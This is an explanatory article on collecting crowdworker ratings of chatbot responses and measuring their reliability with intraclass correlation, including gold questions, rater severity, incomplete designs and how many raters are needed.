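# Crowdsourced Ratings of Chatbot Responses: Gold Questions, Rater Numbers and Intraclass Correlation

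## How crowdworkers come to rate chatbot responses

In crowdsourced rating, researchers measure how good a chatbot is by paying many people online to judge what it writes. These people, called crowdworkers, take on short tasks through a platform such as Prolific. Each item they rate can be a single response or a whole conversation. Researchers average the ratings to rank chatbots or to check an automatic scoring method.

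Crowdsourced rating came to chatbots from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, trace its spread in NLP to a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, which showed that the pooled judgments of non-experts could match those of experts. Much of the later work used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that opened in 2005. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) noted that the company gave no specific reason. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers in the months before the closure and found 100 who had run crowdsourcing studies with written answers. Of those, 53 percent had used Prolific and 47 percent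 Mechanical Turk, and their most common purpose was to evaluate the output of models. Much of the published evidence about crowdworkers therefore comes from a marketplace that has closed, and older results may not hold for Prolific.

### Why people still do the rating

Software can score a chatbot by measuring how closely its reply to each message matches a good reply kept on file, but two good replies to the same message often don't share words. The method works tolerably well for translation because two good translations of a sentence tend to share words. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give the example of a person who suggests going to see a movie tonight. The reply on file turns the idea down and proposes something active, while the chatbot's reply accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both make sense, but they have no words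 in common, so the chatbot's reply scores zero on BLEU, which is based on the word sequences that two texts share. Liu and colleagues found that scores of this kind tracked human judgment weakly for Twitter conversations and not at all for technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system.

An LLM judge, a large language model that rates responses in place of people, avoids this problem because it doesn't need a reply on file. It is also fast and cheap. But its ratings have to be shown to be good, and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the usual evidence is their correlation with human ratings. People's ratings are therefore still used to check LLM judges, even where the judges have replaced people in rating responses. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed NLP conference papers on longer generated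 texts and found more of them using both people and LLM judges to rate the same quality. At one large conference, the share rose from 4 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024, then fell to 12 percent in 2025.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had 468 Prolific workers rate 900 responses to check the LLM judge in *HumanAgencyBench*, which tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to shape their own lives. But the researchers also warned that crowdworkers "are not a source of ground truth" on how an assistant behaves. If they are right, agreement with crowdworkers is only partial evidence that a judge is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on how carefully researchers collected the human ratings.

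### One rating task from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know which of five chatbots gives the most helpful answers to everyday questions. It might draw 100 questions from a log of real users' messages and collect each chatbot's response to every one, which makes 500 items. If the log is full of recipe questions, the comparison will favor the chatbot that answers those best. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) warns that any comparison on a fixed set of messages inherits the bias of that set. Filtering the messages also affects which ones are tested. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019) describes sampling 100 conversation openings after discarding those of ten tokens (roughly, words) or fewer. Such a filter leaves out short messages, which people often send to chatbots.

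Next, the team writes the question. Researchers usually ask about a specific quality, because "How good is this response?" leaves each worker to decide what "good" means. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) showed workers plain statements, such as that the chatbot stays on topic, and asked how far they agreed. Some researchers test several wordings and keep the one that gets the most agreement between workers' ratings. This is sensible, but that wording may not be the closest to what the team wants to know.

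Many studies have crowdworkers answer on a Likert scale, which here means a few ordered points, such as 1 to 5. Ji and colleagues instead used a slider from 0 to 100 with labels only at its two ends, because they reasoned that intermediate labels such as "poor" or "okay" mean different things to different people.

The team then recruits workers by posting a study on Prolific, with an estimate of how long it takes, a reward, and criteria for who may take part, such as fluency in English. Workers who meet the criteria see the study in their list, follow a link to the site that hosts the questions, and submit their answers. The team reviews each submission, then approves and pays for it or, in some cases, rejects it. No worker will rate all 500 responses, so the team gives each one perhaps 20. If it wants five ratings per response, it needs 2,500 ratings and 125 workers. At a minute per rating,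 that is about 42 hours of work, or roughly $330 at Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour. Researchers often use fewer raters. Among the papers that gave numbers, Mei and colleagues found a median of 3 raters and 170 items.

Some of those 125 workers will answer without reading. To catch them, the team can hide an attention check in the task, such as an instruction to select "Strongly Agree", or mix in a gold question, an item whose acceptable answer it knows in advance. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used a gold question in a study where workers judged whether one side of a conversation was a person or a bot. The researchers included a conversation that was very obviously a bot's and excluded anyone who failed to mark it as one. This check and a requirement to finish the whole study removed 4 of the 20 workers. Researchers can't plant a finished conversation when workers talk to the chatbots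 themselves, so Ji and colleagues added a deliberately bad chatbot as a control. It gave random, garbled replies, and they kept only the workers who rated it clearly lower than the real chatbots.

The team then averages the scores, which is complicated because some workers rate more severely than others. Suppose one worker gives three responses 5, 4 and 3, and another gives the same responses 3, 2 and 1. They agree about which is best and by how much. If the team subtracts each worker's own average from that worker's scores, both sets become +1, 0 and −1. Ji and colleagues made this correction, and also rescaled the scores to allow for workers who spread their ratings widely or bunch them together. The correction assumes that every worker saw a similar mix of items. A worker who happened to draw twenty bad responses will have a low average even if she isn't severe, and the correction will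 wrongly raise all her scores.

Finally, the team compares the chatbots' average scores. If one averages 3.9 and another 3.7, a different hundred questions or a different crowd might have reversed the order. The team therefore runs a significance test, which estimates how often a gap that large would occur by chance if the two chatbots were equally good. The averages are more reliable than the individual scores. As Ji and colleagues argue, a single rating can be well off, but truly random errors cancel out over many ratings. A study can therefore rank five chatbots dependably and still provide little evidence about whether response 212 was better than response 213. Collecting more ratings does not remove errors that all go in the same direction.

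### Responses, transcripts and live conversations

The team in this example had its workers rate single responses. This is the cheapest method and the easiest to repeat, since every worker can see exactly the same text, but it misses most of what makes a conversation go well or badly. For example, a chatbot that tells the same joke every third message looks fine when each message is rated separately. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022), a report on a research competition, lists consistency, depth on a topic, adaptation to the user and recovery from errors among the things that only interaction reveals.

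A worker can instead read a finished transcript of somebody else's conversation. The worker can then see repetition and contradiction, and several people can still rate the same transcript. But workers have to guess what the conversation was like for the person in it, and researchers often explicitly ask them to. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Prolific workers read dialogues in which one person recommended movies to another, and rated them from the point of view of the person looking for a movie. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected ratings both from the users themselves and from three outsiders told to judge as if they were the users, so the researchers can check how accurate the outsiders' guesses are.

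In live rating, the worker chats with the chatbot and rates either each response as it arrives or the whole conversation at the end. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* had workers chat about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and mark whether each of the chatbot's responses made sense and was specific to what they had said. Ji and colleagues asked workers to send at least ten messages and then rate the whole conversation. The two methods are not interchangeable. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) saw signs that later responses count more in the final score, perhaps because workers remember them best.

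Live rating takes more time, and opinions differ on its benefits. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) records the hypothesis that it is more reliable than having workers review an excerpt. Ji and colleagues make a narrower claim, that live rating is a highly valid way to judge a chatbot but its reliability can't be taken for granted. Their claim seems better, because a live conversation happens once, with one person, and nobody else can rate it as a participant. Researchers therefore can't check whether several participants agree about the same conversation, but they can repeat the study and check whether the chatbots rank in the same order, as Ji and colleagues did.

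### Scoring one item or choosing between two

Workers can also compare chatbots, either by picking the better of two responses or transcripts or by talking to two chatbots and picking one. In *HAL* (2026), a paper on training chatbots to seem more human, people exchanged at least two turns with each of two models and then chose one of five answers ranging from "Certainly A" to "Certainly B", with a tie in the middle.

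Asking workers to choose between two responses removes the need to correct for harsh workers, because a harsh worker is harsh on both. People are also better at telling two things apart than at placing one thing on an absolute scale, and their scores drift over time. Smith and colleagues found that their ratings depended heavily on the day they were collected, so they had to run all their chatbots at the same time.

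A choice between two responses gives the team less information than a rating, because it shows which response won but not whether both were very poor. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from ten for five chatbots to fifteen for six. Seeing responses side by side draws raters' attention to the most visible difference, which is often length. Smith and colleagues tried both approaches on several pairs of chatbots and found no method that was best for all of them. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues read, 26 percent asked for a simple yes or no, 22 percent used pairwise choice, 22 percent used Likert scales and 21 percent used other numeric scales.

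### Agreeing and being right

The reliability of ratings is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or noise. Ratings are valid if they measure the quality they are meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish the two by type of error, with random error damaging reliability and systematic error damaging validity.

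Suppose five crowdworkers who don't know tax law rate twenty chatbot answers to tax questions for accuracy, and each goes by how thorough and confident an answer sounds. They give the long, assured answers 5 and the short, hesitant ones 2, and they rarely disagree. Their reliability is excellent because the answers do differ in how assured they sound. If the short answers are the correct ones, all five workers are wrong about nearly every answer, and adding a sixth who judges the same way would only increase confidence in the wrong ratings.

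Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found something close to this in real data on news summaries rated by both a panel of crowdworkers and a panel of experts. Each panel's average was reliable, but the two averages were almost unrelated. The panels cannot both have been measuring the same thing, though this result does not show which was right. Intraclass correlation (ICC), the family of statistics that researchers use to quantify reliability, would not have revealed the problem.

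### Where bad ratings come from

Inattention is the most familiar cause. A worker who clicks at random, or gives everything a 4 to finish sooner, usually favors no chatbot, so the main effect is to pull the chatbots' averages together and hide real differences. Severity distorts scores when different workers rate different items, since a response can then score badly because a harsh worker happened to rate it.

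Researchers cause some bad ratings by giving workers unclear instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found undefined criteria and instructions that lacked examples or clear scales. If "helpful" is not defined, one careful worker will reward a response for being correct and another for being kind. Screening for inattentive workers does not solve this problem, because both workers are paying attention.

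Workers who understand the question perfectly can also give different ratings because they have different preferences. For example, one may want three lines and another three paragraphs. Researchers don't have to treat these differences as error, but they implicitly do so when they average the ratings. A response that half the workers love and half detest can then get the same score of 3 as one that everyone finds mediocre.

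The newest cause is software that answers in the worker's place. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* distinguishes participants who use a language model to write free-text answers from automated agents that complete the entire study. The company's check for language-model use covers only free-text questions, so a task that only involves clicking on a scale has to rely on the check for bots. Several copies of one model would probably give fairly similar ratings, so their answers need not look like noise and could make a study appear more reliable than if people had done all the rating.

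## How intraclass correlation is calculated and read

To calculate an intraclass correlation (ICC), researchers split the variation in a set of ratings into variation from the items and variation from error, then divide the item variation by the total. Deciding what counts as error is difficult because there are several defensible answers. In a classic example from 1979, different answers give ICCs as far apart as 0.17 and 0.91 for the same small table of ratings.

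### What goes into a rating

The calculation starts from a simple model of how a rating comes about:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + remainder

Suppose the ratings in a study average 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Response 212 would average 4.3 if every possible worker rated it, so its item effect is +0.8. One worker rates everything half a point lower than other people do, so her rater effect is −0.5. Adding these effects to the average gives an expected rating of 3.8, but she gives the response a 3, so the remainder is −0.8.

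The remainder includes slips, moods and taste. For example, this worker may dislike bulleted lists, and response 212 is full of them. Researchers can tell a slip from a steady dislike only if she rates the same response more than once, and few teams will pay for that. In practice, differences in preference therefore count as error in an ICC.

If the effects are independent of one another, their variances add up:

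V(ratings) = V(item) + V(rater) + V(rem)

Here V(item) is the variance of the item effects, V(rater) the variance of the raters' severity, and V(rem) the variance of the remainder. If two randomly chosen workers rate the same response, their ratings share the item effect and nothing else that varies, so the covariance between them is V(item). Dividing this covariance by the total variance gives the correlation between the two ratings. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, define the ICC as this correlation between two measurements of the same thing. The word "intraclass" distinguishes it from ordinary correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, contrast repeated measurements of people's weight, which belong to one class, with measurements of weight and length, which belong to two.

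### Agreement, consistency and averages

If differences in severity count as error, the result is the agreement form for a single rater:

ICC(A,1) = V(item) / (V(item) + V(rater) + V(rem))

If they don't count, V(rater) drops out and the result is the consistency form:

ICC(C,1) = V(item) / (V(item) + V(rem))

The two workers from earlier, who rated the same three responses 5, 4, 3 and 3, 2, 1, differ only in severity. Their ICC(C,1) is 1.00 and their ICC(A,1) is 0.33.

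Most studies use the average of several ratings. If k raters score each item independently, the error variance of their average is the error variance of one rating divided by k. The k-rater forms are therefore:

ICC(A,k) = V(item) / (V(item) + (V(rater) + V(rem)) / k)

ICC(C,k) = V(item) / (V(item) + V(rem) / k)

In some studies every item has its own raters and nobody rates two items. A low rating might then come from a severe rater or from an ordinary rater who disliked that item, and nothing in the data can separate the two. Researchers have to lump severity and remainder together as one variance within items, V(within), which gives the one-way forms:

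ICC(1) = V(item) / (V(item) + V(within))

ICC(k) = V(item) / (V(item) + V(within) / k)

These have no separate agreement and consistency versions, because telling those apart requires a known V(rater).

The names used here come from a 1996 paper by McGraw and Wong. Many papers still use the older names of Shrout and Fleiss, in which the first number in brackets stands for the study design and the second for the number of raters. Their ICC(2,1) is ICC(A,1), and their ICC(3,1) is ICC(C,1). The old names are easy to misread because "2" and "3" don't suggest agreement or consistency.

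### Working from mean squares

Nobody observes V(item) directly. The traditional way to estimate it uses mean squares, which come from analysis of variance. Shrout and Fleiss demonstrated it on six items that four raters had all scored:

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
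| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The mean square for items is based on the difference between each item's average and the overall average of 5.29. The squares of these six differences add up to 14.05. Multiplying that sum by four, the number of raters, gives 56.21, and dividing by five, one less than the number of items, gives 11.24. The same steps applied to the raters' averages give a mean square for raters of 32.49.

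The remainder is the difference between a rating and the value predicted from the item's average and the rater's average. Item 2's average is 2.29 below the overall average and rater 4's is 1.38 above it, so the predicted rating is about 4.4. Rater 4 gave item 2 a 2, so the remainder is −2.4. Squaring all 24 remainders, adding them and dividing by 15 gives a mean square of 1.02. The divisor is (6 − 1) × (4 − 1), the number of remainders that are free to vary once the averages are known. The one-way forms instead use the mean square within items, which measures how far the four ratings of each item spread around that item's average. Here it is 6.26.

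A mean square for items is not yet an item variance. Even if all six items were equally good, random error would make their averages differ a little. With n items and k raters, and everyone rating everything, theory says what each mean square should come to on average:

- MS(items) = k × V(item) + V(rem)
- MS(raters) = n × V(rater) + V(rem)
- MS(rem) = V(rem)

Solving these for the table gives V(item) = (11.24 − 1.02) / 4 = 2.56, V(rater) = (32.49 − 1.02) / 6 = 5.24, and V(rem) = 1.02. All the two-way ICCs follow from those three numbers. Statistical software usually skips this step and puts the mean squares straight into a formula:

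| Form | Shrout and Fleiss name | Formula | Result, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1) | ICC(1,1) | (MS(items) − MS(within)) / (MS(items) + (k − 1) × MS(within)) | 0.17 |
| ICC(A,1) | ICC(2,1) | (MS(items) − MS(rem)) / (MS(items) + (k − 1) × MS(rem) + k × (MS(raters) − MS(rem)) / n) | 0.29 |
| ICC(C,1) | ICC(3,1) | (MS(items) − MS(rem)) / (MS(items) + (k − 1) × MS(rem)) | 0.71 |
| ICC(k) | ICC(1,k) | (MS(items) − MS(within)) / MS(items) | 0.44 |
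| ICC(A,k) | ICC(2,k) | (MS(items) − MS(rem)) / (MS(items) + (MS(raters) − MS(rem)) / n) | 0.62 |
| ICC(C,k) | ICC(3,k) | (MS(items) − MS(rem)) / MS(items) | 0.91 |

Versions of these formulas copied from elsewhere may have an error in the top row. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) prints k + 1 there instead of k − 1, which would turn 0.17 into 0.12. An estimate can be negative when the items differ less than expected from noise alone. A variance can't be negative, so Liljequist and colleagues treat such a result as an unlucky estimate, most likely in a small sample.

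### Why one table gives six answers

The gap between ICC(A,1), at 0.29, and ICC(C,1), at 0.71, comes entirely from differences in how severely the raters score. Rater 1 averages 7.67 and rater 2 averages 2.50, yet both give item 5 their highest score. V(rater) makes up 59 percent of the total variance, which ICC(A,1) counts as error and ICC(C,1) leaves out.

ICC(1) and ICC(A,1) both count rater severity as error, but ICC(1) is lower because its one-way formula assumes that each item had its own raters. Some items would then have drawn harsher raters by chance, so the formula subtracts an allowance for this from the mean square for items. Here the same four raters rated all six items, so the formula subtracts too much. Liljequist and colleagues calculate the excess as V(rater) / k. In this table that is 5.24 / 4, or 1.31, which cuts the estimated item variance from 2.56 to 1.24. Shrout and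 Fleiss warn that researchers are likely to make the mistake of using the one-way formula on such data, and that on average this understates reliability. The ICC(1) of 0.17 would have been correct if 24 different people had produced the 24 ratings.

Averaging four raters' scores raises the consistency coefficient from 0.71 for a single rater, ICC(C,1), to 0.91, because it divides the already small residual variance by four. The agreement coefficient rises only from 0.29 to 0.62, because it also counts differences in how harshly raters score. A group of four can still be harsh overall, and a new group might score every item a point or two higher.

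### Choosing a form

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2024), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, reduce the choice of coefficient to a few questions about the study: whether each rater scored more than one item, whether the scores will be used as absolute levels or only to compare items, whether the final scores will be single ratings or averages, and whether every rater rated every item.

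When choosing a form of ICC for chatbot ratings, researchers usually need to think about whether absolute scores matter. If a company will release a chatbot only when its responses average at least 4 out of 5, harsh raters could keep a good chatbot from being released. Rater severity then counts as error, and the company needs an agreement form. If the company wants to know which responses are better, and the same workers rated them all, severity cancels out and a consistency form is enough. Consistency is also enough for correlating human ratings with an LLM judge's scores, again provided the same people rated every item.

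Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which several judges each score a separate sample and the researcher pools all the scores. The pooled data then include the differences between judges, so the agreement form of the intraclass correlation is right even for a comparison. If the researcher instead makes the comparison separately for each judge and pools the resulting differences, the consistency form is right. By the same reasoning, a team can use consistency if each crowdworker rates responses from all five chatbots and the team compares the chatbots within each worker.

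The choice between the single-rater and k-rater ICC depends on how people will use the scores, whatever the number of raters in the reliability study. Suppose three workers rate each response in a pilot but only one does in the main study. The single-rater ICC describes the main study, and the three-rater figure would overstate its reliability. Shrout and Fleiss describe a researcher who reported a reliability of 0.90 for ratings of people's warmth, averaged over 30 observers, and then drew conclusions about what single observers perceive, although the reliability of one observer was below 0.30. In *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), Wong and Paritosh found the opposite problem in language research, where papers often report single-rater reliability for data that people use as averages. In a well-known set of word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity, reliability was 0.590 for one rater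 and 0.950 for the average. They recommend reporting both, because the single-rater figure describes the rating process and the k-rater figure describes the data that people use.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing ICC(1), ICC(A,1) and ICC(C,1) and comparing them, instead of choosing a model at the start. Three nearly equal values suggest that severity is negligible. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, severity is present, ICC(1) is misleading, and the other two are both worth reporting. This is a good check for a complete table of ratings, but whether severity counts as error depends on what the scores are for.

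### Are the raters fixed?

Shrout and Fleiss also asked whether the raters are a sample from a larger group (random raters) or "the only judges of interest" (fixed raters). They tied agreement to random raters and consistency to fixed ones. To justify using consistency with fixed raters, they described a study in which the same judges do all the rating and the researcher correlates their average rating with another variable. The judges' severity can't affect that correlation, so an index that penalizes it would be too low. They were answering the statistician Bartko, who held that consistency is never a proper measure of rater reliability.

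Ten Hove and colleagues think raters should seldom, if ever, be treated as fixed. The raters in a study are almost never all the raters there could be. The fixed forms also require every rater to score every item, which few projects can manage. And an ICC is meant to generalize from some raters to others, so its meaning is unclear if there are no others. They apply this even to the judges of the US Supreme Court, because its membership changes, though slowly. Two parents rating their own child are irreplaceable, but nobody wants to generalize from them to other raters, so there is no reason to calculate an ICC.

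The dispute has little effect on the arithmetic. Liljequist and colleagues show that fixed and random raters lead to the same formulas for ICC(A,1) and ICC(C,1), and Koo and Li also place the difference in the design and interpretation. However, the traditional fixed model requires each item's rater-by-item effects to add up to zero. This makes the effects negatively correlated, and correcting for that requires separating raters' tastes from random slips. Shrout and Fleiss had to assume that there were no rater-by-item effects in order to give a k-rater formula for fixed raters.

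Ten Hove and colleagues have the better argument. The example with one set of judges is a good reason to ignore severity, but researchers can do that and still treat the raters as a sample, as McGraw and Wong later made explicit. Crowdworkers should almost certainly be treated as a sample, because anyone who repeats the study will get different people. They are whoever took the task that day, not a random sample of the public or even of the platform's members. Ten Hove and colleagues say that convenience samples like this still count as random raters, but they warn that the results may not generalize to the population of interest. Smith and colleagues saw ratings swing from day to day, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

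### When each worker rates only some of the items

All the mean-square formulas for the two-way forms need a full table. The handbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation* points out that neither Shrout and Fleiss nor McGraw and Wong dealt with missing ratings. In the earlier example of 500 responses and 125 crowdworkers, each worker rates only 20 responses, so 96 percent of the table is empty.

The formulas fail when the table has gaps because they depend on every item getting the same mix of harsh and lenient raters. In a full table this holds, so rater severity doesn't affect the differences between item averages. With gaps, some items get harsher raters than others, and the mean square for items no longer estimates k × V(item) + V(rem).

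Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025) tested ways around this in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability from Planned Incomplete Data*. They simulated ratings with known variances so that they could see how close each method came to the true values. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 48 combinations of conditions, with 3 to 10 raters, 30 or 200 items, two or three ratings per item, and up to 80 percent of the table missing.

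The best-performing method fits the model of item, rater and remainder effects directly, by maximum likelihood. It finds the three variances that make the observed ratings most probable, and it uses only the ratings that exist, so gaps are not a problem in themselves. This method gave accurate ICCs in every condition and took a few seconds. A Bayesian version of the model underestimated agreement when there were few items. A method that treats each rater as a separate variable overestimated consistency when 80 percent of the ratings were missing, and it sometimes ran for hours. The ordinary one-way formula, which ignores who gave which rating, estimated ICC(A,1) well but consistently underestimated ICC(C,1), and its confidence intervals were too narrow.

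They recommend a Monte Carlo method for the intervals. It draws many sets of plausible variances around the estimates, calculates an ICC from each set, and takes the range that holds the middle 95 percent. This works better than the usual method of adding and subtracting a margin, because ICCs cluster near 1 and their uncertainty is lopsided. The intervals for agreement were still too narrow when most of the table was empty.

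They then applied the method to real ratings of 29 trainee clinicians, each scored by two of six raters. The variances were 6.40 for trainees, 1.09 for raters and 1.44 for the remainder. ICC(A,1) was 0.72, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.90, and ICC(C,1) was 0.82, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.92. The software also printed a consistency of 0.96 for the average of all six raters. No trainee had six ratings, so this figure doesn't apply to the data collected, but a hurried researcher could easily report it.

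The right consistency figure for averages in an incomplete design is another form, which ten Hove and colleagues call ICC(Q,k):

ICC(Q,k) = V(item) / (V(item) + q × V(rater) + V(rem) / k)

The new quantity q measures how little the items' sets of raters overlap. The formula becomes ICC(C,k) when every item has the same raters (q = 0) and ICC(A,k) when no two items share a rater (q = 1/k). When q is between these values, some of the variation in rater severity counts as error even when the scores are used only to compare items, because some items had harsher raters than others. If the number of ratings varies from item to item, k is the harmonic mean of those numbers. For the trainees, q was 0.345 and the formula gave 0.85.

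Crowdsourced studies usually have little overlap between the raters of different responses. With 125 workers who each rate 20 of 500 responses, two responses share a rater less than a fifth of the time, and q is 0.192, close to its maximum of 0.200. If the variances were those of the 1979 table, in which raters differ extremely in severity, ICC(C,5) would be 0.93 and ICC(Q,5) would be 0.68. A team that reported ICC(C,5), the consistency figure, would overstate the reliability of its averages. It could recover much of the difference by first subtracting each worker's average from their ratings, as Ji and colleagues did. An average over 20 randomly assigned responses would estimate a worker's severity with an error variance of about 0.18, far below the variance of 5.24 that the correction removes. If workers hardly differed in severity, the same correction would mostly add noise.

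The simulations don't fully represent crowdsourcing, because they had at most 10 raters and used continuous ratings instead of a five-point Likert scale. Having over a hundred workers should help, since the weakest results came from estimating V(rater) from only a few people. The assumption that gaps in the table are unrelated to the ratings is a more serious worry. Random assignment meets this assumption unless workers quit when they see long or unpleasant responses.

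### The spread of the items

An ICC depends on the items as well as the raters, so the same raters can get a high ICC on one set of items and a low one on another. Suppose the error variance of a single rating is 1. If the items also have a variance of 1, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. If the items are more alike and have a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20, even though the raters' typical error is the same size.

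Raw agreement can rise while the ICC falls. If nearly every response deserves a 4, two workers who give nearly every response a 4 will agree almost all the time, but their ICC will be close to zero because there are so few differences to detect. Królikowska, Reichert and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, note that similar patients likewise produce higher raw agreement but lower reliability than varied patients.

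This affects chatbot studies in two ways. As chatbots improve, their responses to easy questions become more alike, so ICCs should fall even if crowdworkers are as good as ever. A low ICC still means that the ratings distinguish those responses poorly, but it doesn't prove that the workers were careless. Teams can also raise an ICC without improving anything. Suppose a team takes the items with a variance of 0.25 and replaces one in five with a garbled response from a control system, three points worse than the rest. The item variance rises to 1.69 and the ICC rises from 0.20 to 0.63, only because the raters can tell garbled responses from normal ones. Researchers should therefore leave control items out of the ICC and use them only for screening.

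Ten Hove and colleagues ask researchers to publish all the variance components along with the ICC. Readers could then see whether a low ICC came from large errors or from similar items, and could calculate any of the other forms of the ICC.

### How high is high enough?

Many papers cite Koo and Li's bands, in which an ICC below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 is good, and above 0.90 is excellent. Koo and Li apply the bands to the 95 percent confidence interval, because the ICC from one study is an estimate that would differ with another sample of items and raters. If the interval runs from 0.83 to 0.94, they call the reliability "good to excellent" wherever the estimate falls.

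An ICC from a small study can be very imprecise. The ICC(C,1) of 0.71 in the 1979 table is in the moderate range, but its 95 percent interval, from the formula that Shrout and Fleiss give, runs from about 0.34 (poor) to 0.95 (excellent). The table has only six items, which is too few. Koo and Li suggest at least 30 varied items and three raters.

They also say that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. In *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, Hughes (2022) uses an older set of labels in which 0.45 is "moderate" and 0.71 is "substantial", though he advises caution with any such scale. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether labels meant for single ratings should apply to averages. If they do, a team can reach a higher band just by paying for more raters.

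Liljequist and colleagues suggest starting from the size of error that a study can tolerate. At an ICC of 0.80, the standard deviation of the error in a rating is half the standard deviation between items, which may be fine for a rough ranking. If the error must stay below a tenth of the standard deviation between items, the ICC has to be about 0.99. A fixed pass mark doesn't account for the tolerable error or the spread of the items, so two equally careful studies can fall on opposite sides of it. A team that wants to know whether a gap of 0.2 between two chatbots is real will learn more from the error variance and the number of ratings than from a label like "good".

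### Pearson correlation, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Papers on chatbots often report other coefficients, some of them closely related to the ICC. Pearson correlation compares two raters at a time. Like the consistency ICC, it is unaffected by differences in severity, but it is also unaffected by how widely each rater spreads the scores. If one worker rates three responses 1, 3 and 5 and another rates them 2, 3 and 4, their Pearson correlation is 1, while their ICC(C,1) is 0.80. In the 1979 table, the Pearson correlations for the six pairs of raters range from 0.72 to 0.89 and average 0.76, a little above the ICC(C,1) of 0.71.

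Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort items into categories, and it measures how much more often they agree than they would by chance. It makes little sense on a fine scale, because a 71 and a 73 on a slider from 0 to 100 would count as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Wong and Paritosh cite a 1973 proof by Fleiss and Cohen that kappa with quadratic weights is equivalent to an ICC.

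Krippendorff's alpha is the one that readers of crowdsourcing papers will meet most often, because it accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and researchers choose how to measure disagreement. For interval scales, where the steps are equal in size, Krippendorff recommends squared differences, according to *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a paper about software for calculating it. Hughes shows that alpha then becomes:

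alpha = 1 − MS(within) / MS(total)

MS(total) is the variance of all the ratings. Interval alpha estimates the same quantity as the one-way ICC(1). For the 1979 table, MS(total) is 7.35, so alpha is 1 − 6.26 / 7.35, or 0.15, against an ICC(1) of 0.17. Alpha is slightly lower because MS(total) is biased downward when there are few items. In simulations with 64 ratings, Hughes found that the bias reached nearly 10 percent with 16 items and 4 raters, and about 30 percent with 4 items and 16 raters. The bias nearly disappears with hundreds of items, so interval alpha and ICC(1) should be almost equal in a typical crowdsourced study.

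Alpha therefore has the limits of ICC(1). It counts differences in workers' severity as error, so it can be low even when they rank the responses in the same order. It also describes single ratings rather than averages. When Wong and Paritosh had two new groups of 13 people rate the word pairs again, alpha was 0.574 for single ratings, but 0.940 when they averaged each group's ratings and calculated it between the two sets of averages. A paper can therefore report an alpha of 0.3 and rank chatbots on averages of ten ratings without contradiction, because alpha has to be converted before it can be used to judge the reliability of those averages.

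## How many raters each response needs

The reliability of an average rating depends on the reliability of a single rating and the number of ratings averaged. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, relates these three quantities. Researchers use it to convert a single-rater ICC into a k-rater ICC, or to work out how many raters they need for a target reliability.

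### The Spearman-Brown formula

Let r be the single-rater ICC. If a single rating has a variance of 1, then r of that variance comes from the items and 1 − r is error. Averaging k ratings divides the error by k, so:

k-rater reliability = r / (r + (1 − r) / k)

Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the usual form:

k-rater reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If R is the reliability that a team wants, solving for k gives:

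k = R (1 − r) / (r (1 − R))

If the target reliability R is 0.75, where Koo and Li's "good" band begins, then R / (1 − R) is 3. Each response then needs 3 × 0.70 / 0.30 = 7 raters if the single-rater ICC is 0.30, and 3 × 0.88 / 0.12 = 22 if it is 0.12.

| Single-rater ICC | Reliability with 3 raters | Raters needed for 0.75 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.29 | 22 | 66 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 7 | 21 |
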